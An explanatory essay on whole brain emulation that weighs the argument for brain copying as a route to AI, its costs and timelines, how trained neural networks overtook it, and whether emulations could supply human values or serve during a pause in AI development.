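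The Wellcome Trust's estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for the mouse covers only mapping its brain, and faster proofreading could make that figure far too high. Zanichelli and colleagues expect comprehensive mouse programmes to need anywhere from $100 million to billions of dollars. None of these figures comes with a firm date for an emulation. Even with a complete map, modellers would have to infer how most of the neurons behave.

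The Allen Institute says human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away", assuming an unprecedented financial commitment, a computer the size of a data centre, and methods for predicting what neurons do from their structure. Imaging alone could cost from $4 billion, if fast expansion microscopy works at the necessary resolution, to hundreds of billions with electron microscopes. Tracing would add trillions at today's cost per neuron. The estimate is therefore a guess about future technology, and Markram's ten-year promise is a reason to treat it with caution.

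## Could brain emulation serve as a fallback route to AI?

Copying a human brain is probably possible in principle, but AI developers no longer need it as a fallback. They have built highly capable systems by training neural networks on data, without having to write out the systems' skills or copy anyone's brain. Many people who still favour emulation do so because they think a copied person might keep human values.

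### The argument and where it came from

In full, the fallback argument has four premises:

1. The brain's abilities come from physical processes that a computer can reproduce.
2. People can copy the brain's parts, and the rules by which they interact, without understanding how the whole produces intelligence.
3. Scanners and computers will become good enough to do this for a whole human brain.
4. A sufficiently faithful copy would be as intelligent as the original.

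If all four are true, people can build human-level AI even if nobody works out how to write it. The argument combines claims by several authors, and the early texts support it less fully than people tend to assume.

In *After Life*, adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) imagined a robot surgeon that copies a conscious patient's brain layer by layer. The surgeon writes a program that models each layer, lets the patient test it by pressing a button, and then removes the cells. By the end, the patient's mind runs on a computer. But Moravec offered this as a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines, which he expected to come from robotics and conventional AI research. The story also doesn't support the second premise, because the surgeon relies on "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture".

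Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, proposed using the brain to solve the software problem. He argued that neuroscientists would need to discover only a few learning rules, perhaps two or three, and a fairly simple starting structure. The system would then learn from cameras and microphones. His evidence was that much of the cortex seems to get its specialised functions from its input. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, it became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille. Bostrom said his plan, which is based on the brain's principles, wouldn't require a biologically realistic model. He mentioned copying a particular person's brain only in a 2005 postscript, as an extreme version of the same method.

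The second premise comes mainly from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. They also explained that emulation was attractive as a plan because it had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument most formally in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it, and that an emulation would be AI, so there will be AI unless "defeaters" prevent it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. Bostrom described the method as "plagiarising nature" in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014).

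Some supporters of brain emulation were more interested in survival than in AI. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) discusses emulation as a proposed way to live on after the body dies.

### Can a computer reproduce what a brain does?

Several philosophers and scientists have denied the first premise. In 1961 J. R. Lucas based an objection on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true, so the mind must be more than a machine. The usual reply is that the mathematician can know this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody can be sure that their own reasoning is consistent. Computers now also prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so Gödel's limit doesn't prevent machines from doing advanced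 mathematics.

The physicist Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't consist of following rules. Chalmers replied that AI doesn't have to run on an ordinary computer. If the brain works by some unusual physical mechanism, as Penrose accepts, people could build other machines that use it.

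That reply supports the possibility of AI more than it supports the fallback plan. If thinking did need special quantum processes, a data centre full of accelerators couldn't run an emulation, and engineers would first have to invent a new type of machine. A better defence of the plan is that there is little evidence that human thought depends on such processes. Sandberg and Bostrom need only the modest assumption that anything uncomputable in the brain has no relevant effect on behaviour.

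In The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated the unresolved question of whether brain activity should be called computation. The fallback argument doesn't depend on the answer, because computers can simulate things that aren't computations, such as storms. Critics say a simulated brain would lack a mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. The comparison is weaker for intelligence, because much of what an intelligent brain produces is information. A mathematical proof, for example, is no less valid if a simulated brain produces it.

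This also answers most of the doubts about the fourth premise. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers disagrees, but points out that the dispute doesn't affect the argument if intelligence is measured by behaviour alone. That is enough for someone who wants AI to do useful work, but not for someone who hopes to survive as an emulation or worries about how people would treat one.

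Some aspects of the mind might also be non-physical and still affect behaviour. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

### How much must the copiers understand?

The second premise depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on its fine details. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and fades without following each atom, but no accurate shortcut exists for a turbulent fluid, where small disturbances keep growing. A brain emulation needs some level, above single atoms, at which builders can ignore everything smaller. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation isn't feasible if no such level exists.

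Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which is evidence that the brain is sensitive to small disturbances. That doesn't rule out scale separation, because a model can include single neurons and still ignore their molecules. At the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants in an informal poll expected the right level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two thought simpler models might be enough, and two others thought builders might have to include the states or positions of protein complexes, at least at first.

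Builders need less understanding of the brain if they simulate it in more detail, since physicists understand molecules better than anyone understands the functions of brain areas. But more detail takes more computing power. Chalmers supports his premise about emulation partly by saying that a computer can simulate the physics of any machine as closely as anyone wants, but even modelling the distribution of protein complexes would take an estimated 10^30 FLOP/s, or more than 500 billion supercomputers like El Capitan. Builders will therefore need simplified models, and they can't choose the simplifications without knowing which details matter.

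Sandberg and Bostrom concede part of this, saying that emulation requires "some functional understanding" because researchers need theories to decide which data to collect and how to test the result. Later work suggests that they need a great deal of this understanding. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring a neuron's function from its structure an unsolved challenge. Wiring may also explain less than Sandberg and Bostrom hoped. At a meeting of thirty researchers, Barry Bentley said that synapses directly connect only about 1% of the neuron pairs whose activity is correlated in *C. elegans*, according to the Foresight Institute's report *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). Many of the other pairs could be linked through intermediate neurons, but Bentley took the figure as a sign that chemicals released outside synapses matter too.

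The second premise is therefore only partly true. Someone copying a brain wouldn't need to know why a certain arrangement of neurons can write a poem or plan a journey, but they would need accurate rules for how each kind of part behaves, including how it changes over hours and days. Nobody has those rules even for the worm.

### Would AI developers use the knowledge first?

If neuroscientists learned enough to copy a brain, they would probably learn some of its general principles along the way. AI developers could then use those principles in their own systems long before anyone had a faithful copy. Bostrom's 1998 paper proposed roughly this approach.

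The objection doesn't change the fallback argument's conclusion, because brain-inspired AI is still AI, but it undermines the expectation that the result would resemble a person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, points out that an AI that copies only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike humans. A learning rule taken from the cortex could make a system better at learning without giving it human emotions or loyalties, since those may depend on other parts of the brain.

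### What the argument says about dates

The brain shows that matter can be arranged to produce human intelligence. The fallback argument combines this with the claim that people could eventually reproduce the arrangement. Neither claim establishes when that would happen, but writers have often used the argument to support forecasts.

An emulation can't exist until its scan, its rules for how neurons behave and its computer are all ready:

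date of emulation = latest of (date of scan, date of rules, date of computer)

Hardware trends can predict only when a powerful enough computer will be available. Forecasts like Moravec's and Kurzweil's relied heavily on those trends. Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful, and described their calculations as a way to find the earliest time an emulation at a given level of detail and price would be possible. They also listed AI as a technology that might overtake emulation.

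Chalmers deliberately kept his timing loose, using "before long" to mean within centuries. He thought the main obstacle to AI was software, so hardware trends were a poor guide to timing. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, by 2040, but put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half.

Bostrom's 1998 paper is a good test of the method because it gave separate dates for hardware and software. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts were correct. He also made "a wild guess" that researchers would know the brain's basic principles well enough in fifteen years, by about 2012, but they still don't. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

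A rough calculation shows how little the shortage of arithmetic explains. An event-driven emulation of moderate detail needs about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and training a recent leading AI model takes about 10^26 FLOP:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s) ≈ 3.1 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten years

The computing used for one such model could therefore run an emulated brain for a decade, if the machine had enough memory. Developers couldn't use it that way because they had no brain scan to load and no adequate rules for simulating the neurons.

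### Training as a third way

Besides writing an intelligent program or copying a brain, another possible route to AI is to build a machine that learns. In 1950 the computer scientist Alan Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. Chalmers listed machine learning and artificial evolution as separate routes to AI, alongside emulation and direct programming. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out the others.

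Training a language model works roughly as follows:

1. Programmers choose the network's structure and set its weights to random values.
2. The network reads a passage of text and predicts the next token.
3. The program compares the prediction with the real token and calculates an error, L.
4. A method called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error.
5. The program changes each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

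new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is the effect of the weight on the error, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further, for instance by having it attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. They write the training program, but they don't write instructions for proving a theorem or finding a bug, because the model learns those skills in training and stores them in its weights.

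Bostrom expected little from backpropagation in 1998. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", and that it needed detailed feedback that real situations rarely provide. Both problems proved manageable. In 2012, the year of his guess for neuroscience, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used backpropagation on two graphics chips to train a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons. It recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. Language models get the detailed feedback they need from text, because every passage already contains the correct next word.

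Training also had practical advantages over emulation. A partly trained or small model can still translate a sentence or sort photographs, so companies could earn money from early versions and use it to pay for bigger ones. A partial brain emulation is of little use outside neuroscience. Developers could also measure a model's error after every training step, while researchers trying to emulate a brain often can't tell which missing detail made the result wrong. Text was already available in digital form, whereas scanning a single human brain for emulation could cost billions of dollars.

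Chalmers correctly expected learning to be easier to extend than emulation. Once an emulation is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. With learning, a developer can improve the method or run it for longer on more data. By late 2026, trained models had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

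Supporters of emulation were right that people could obtain intelligence without first understanding it, as AI developers have done. Researchers can read every weight in a trained model but can explain only a small part of how those weights produce its answers.

### How much did neuroscience contribute?

The basic form of trained models comes from ideas about the brain. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when its inputs pass a threshold. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built networks of such units that learned their weights from examples. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in one small part of a scene, which inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's image-recognition network of 1980. Convolutional networks, including the 2012 system, descend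 from Fukushima's network. Reinforcement learning drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn from rewards.

The brain also gave researchers a reason to keep working on neural networks, which performed poorly for long periods. Moravec compared their abilities in the late 1980s to the simple learning of slugs, but researchers could point to the brain as evidence that a network of neurons can produce intelligence.

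However, most of these borrowings are from before 1990, and the methods behind the recent gains have other origins. Backpropagation is an application of calculus, and Bostrom described it as "biologically unrealistic". Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the network design in most language models, in 2017. They wanted a design that let chips process all the words of a sentence at once. Claude Shannon was studying text prediction, the task used to train language models, around 1950. Companies had developed graphics chips for video games before researchers used them to train neural networks.

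Some resemblances between brains and trained networks are also poor evidence that AI borrowed from neuroscience. Networks trained to recognise objects develop units whose responses help predict those of neurons in the visual cortex, although nobody designed the units to match. This may be because similar tasks have similar solutions. Neuroscience has also borrowed from AI. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used a theory from reinforcement learning to explain why certain dopamine neurons fire when a reward is better than expected.

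The research most useful for emulation seems to have contributed almost nothing to AI. The first map of a worm's wiring appeared in 1986, the same year that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation widely known. Forty years later, nearly all leading AI models are trained with backpropagation, but no one has yet used the worm's wiring map to build a faithful digital worm. Neuroscience gave AI an important starting point, and perhaps the motivation to continue, but it probably had little to do with the progress since 2012.

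### Emulation as a source of human values

Human-level abilities now appear to be within reach of trained models, so the debate about emulation has moved to safety. The Foresight Institute describes emulation as a way to produce software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". AI developers have to instil good behaviour through training, and can't be certain how a model will act in new circumstances. A faithful copy of a kind and sensible person would already care about other people. Its colleagues could also judge its character as they would a person's, from its history and from conversations with people who knew the original.

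How well this works depends on how accurate the copy is, and the parts that matter most may be the hardest to copy. Small chemical changes can alter a person's mood, memory and judgement, as happens with alcohol and many medicines. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start as a recognisable copy but develop a different personality. Modellers who lack biological data might fill the gaps by training parts of the emulation to perform well. That could make it more capable without making it more like the original person, which would weaken the reason for trusting it.

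Even a perfect copy of a person would be in a position no human has been in. It might think several times faster than its colleagues, copy itself and edit its own mind. Someone who behaves well in ordinary life might not stay trustworthy with those powers. Developers can at least test a trained model thousands of times and retrain it if it fails, but doing the same to an emulated person would be hard to justify. At the Foresight workshop, the philosopher Robert Long argued that emulations would be an easy case for moral consideration because they are similar to humans.

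A more limited proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values and use the results to train other AI systems. This would take far fewer emulations than creating a workforce of them. But researchers can already ask living people what they value, and human writing contains a vast amount of moral reasoning. An emulation would add something only if the brain's mechanisms contain important information that doesn't show up in what people say and do.

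### Emulation during a pause in AI development

Emulations might be more useful if governments agreed to stop building more powerful AI. Copies of trusted scientists could then work on making AI safe, without anyone having to create a new and possibly dangerous kind of mind. The Foresight Institute named three conditions for trying to speed up emulation: dangerous AI must not arrive very soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation considerably, and that effort must not create other serious risks. A pause would help with the first.

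The pause would have to last until the emulations were ready. Suppose that emulation would take T months from the start of the pause, that early research could shorten this by Δ months, and that the pause has a constant risk h of collapsing each month. The early research makes the difference only if the pause survives until the earlier date but collapses before the later one. The chance of that is

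e^(−h(T−Δ)) − e^(−hT).

If emulation would take 12 months, saving one month raises the chance of success by at most about 3 percentage points, however likely the pause is to collapse. Saving six months could raise it by up to 25 points. The gain is small if the pause is very stable, because the emulations would arrive in time anyway, or very fragile, because they would arrive too late in either case.

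A build time of 12 months is also extremely optimistic. It assumes that AI systems have taken over most of the research, and even then some steps would be slow. For example, human neurons grown from stem cells take months to mature, and researchers would want to test the whole process on animals before destroying a human brain. If emulation took 20 years, saving one month would add less than 0.2 points. The case for emulation during a pause is therefore strongest if people expect the pause to last decades, but then there is less need to hurry.

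### Too late and too expensive?

Trained models already do skilled work, while human emulation is probably decades away. If AI keeps improving, machines will be far more capable by the time the first person is emulated. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted an economy made up mostly of copies of the most productive humans, working long hours for subsistence wages. His forecast depends on cheap emulations arriving before other AI systems can do the same jobs, which now looks unlikely.

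An emulation would also be expensive to run. It would need roughly 20,000 H100s, at roughly $40,000 an hour, so each hour of human thought would cost about $8,000 even if the emulation ran at five times normal speed. If one copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 of those chips, the same hardware could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. Jacob Cannell told the Foresight workshop that emulation would have to cost no more than human-level AI to make economic sense.

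Cheaper chips won't close this gap, because they make trained models cheaper too. Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation might save more money, but nobody knows whether the smaller network would still resemble the person after a year of new experiences.

Supporters can answer that AI may speed up emulation research as much as it speeds up everything else. Robert McIntyre, who runs the brain-preservation company Nectome, told the same workshop that it might be possible to upload a human brain within five years, by May 2028. He thought that scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Only about one cubic millimetre of human brain has been imaged in enough detail so far, so his date looks very unlikely. AI could shorten much of the remaining analysis, but it would help less with the physical work of slicing, staining and imaging a brain.

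Cost matters less if an emulation isn't meant for ordinary work. Someone who wants to survive as an emulation won't care that an AI model can do a job for less money. Smaller emulations are also useful in their own right. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a faithful model could help scientists understand memory and decisions, and let doctors test treatments more quickly and cheaply.

### Could the research do harm?

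The most serious objection to pursuing emulation is that its risks may come before its benefits. A human emulation can't offer trustworthy human judgement until nearly everything in it works. Long before that, researchers might discover how the brain learns so much from so little experience. AI developers could quickly use that discovery in their own systems, which would have none of the safety that people hope for from a complete human copy. A partly successful research programme could therefore do more harm than good.

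The Foresight Institute acknowledges this concern and reports no consensus about it. The main evidence against it is that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. Spending on emulation is also tiny compared with spending on AI, so stopping it might slow AI down very little. But neuroscientists may have contributed little because they still don't know how the brain learns, and a successful emulation programme would have to find that out.

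Emulation research can't do much to speed up AI unless the brain's learning methods are better than those of trained models. If they are far better, the research could be dangerous, and people would have reason to keep some results secret. Secrecy would be hard to maintain in a project that needs neuroscientists, microscope builders and chip designers from many institutions.

The risk of speeding up AI also depends on the kind of research. A wiring map would probably help AI developers less than a working theory of plasticity, so funders worried about this risk could support scanning and wiring maps first. Research on the rules of learning, which any useful human emulation also needs, could wait until people have a better idea of how to handle them.
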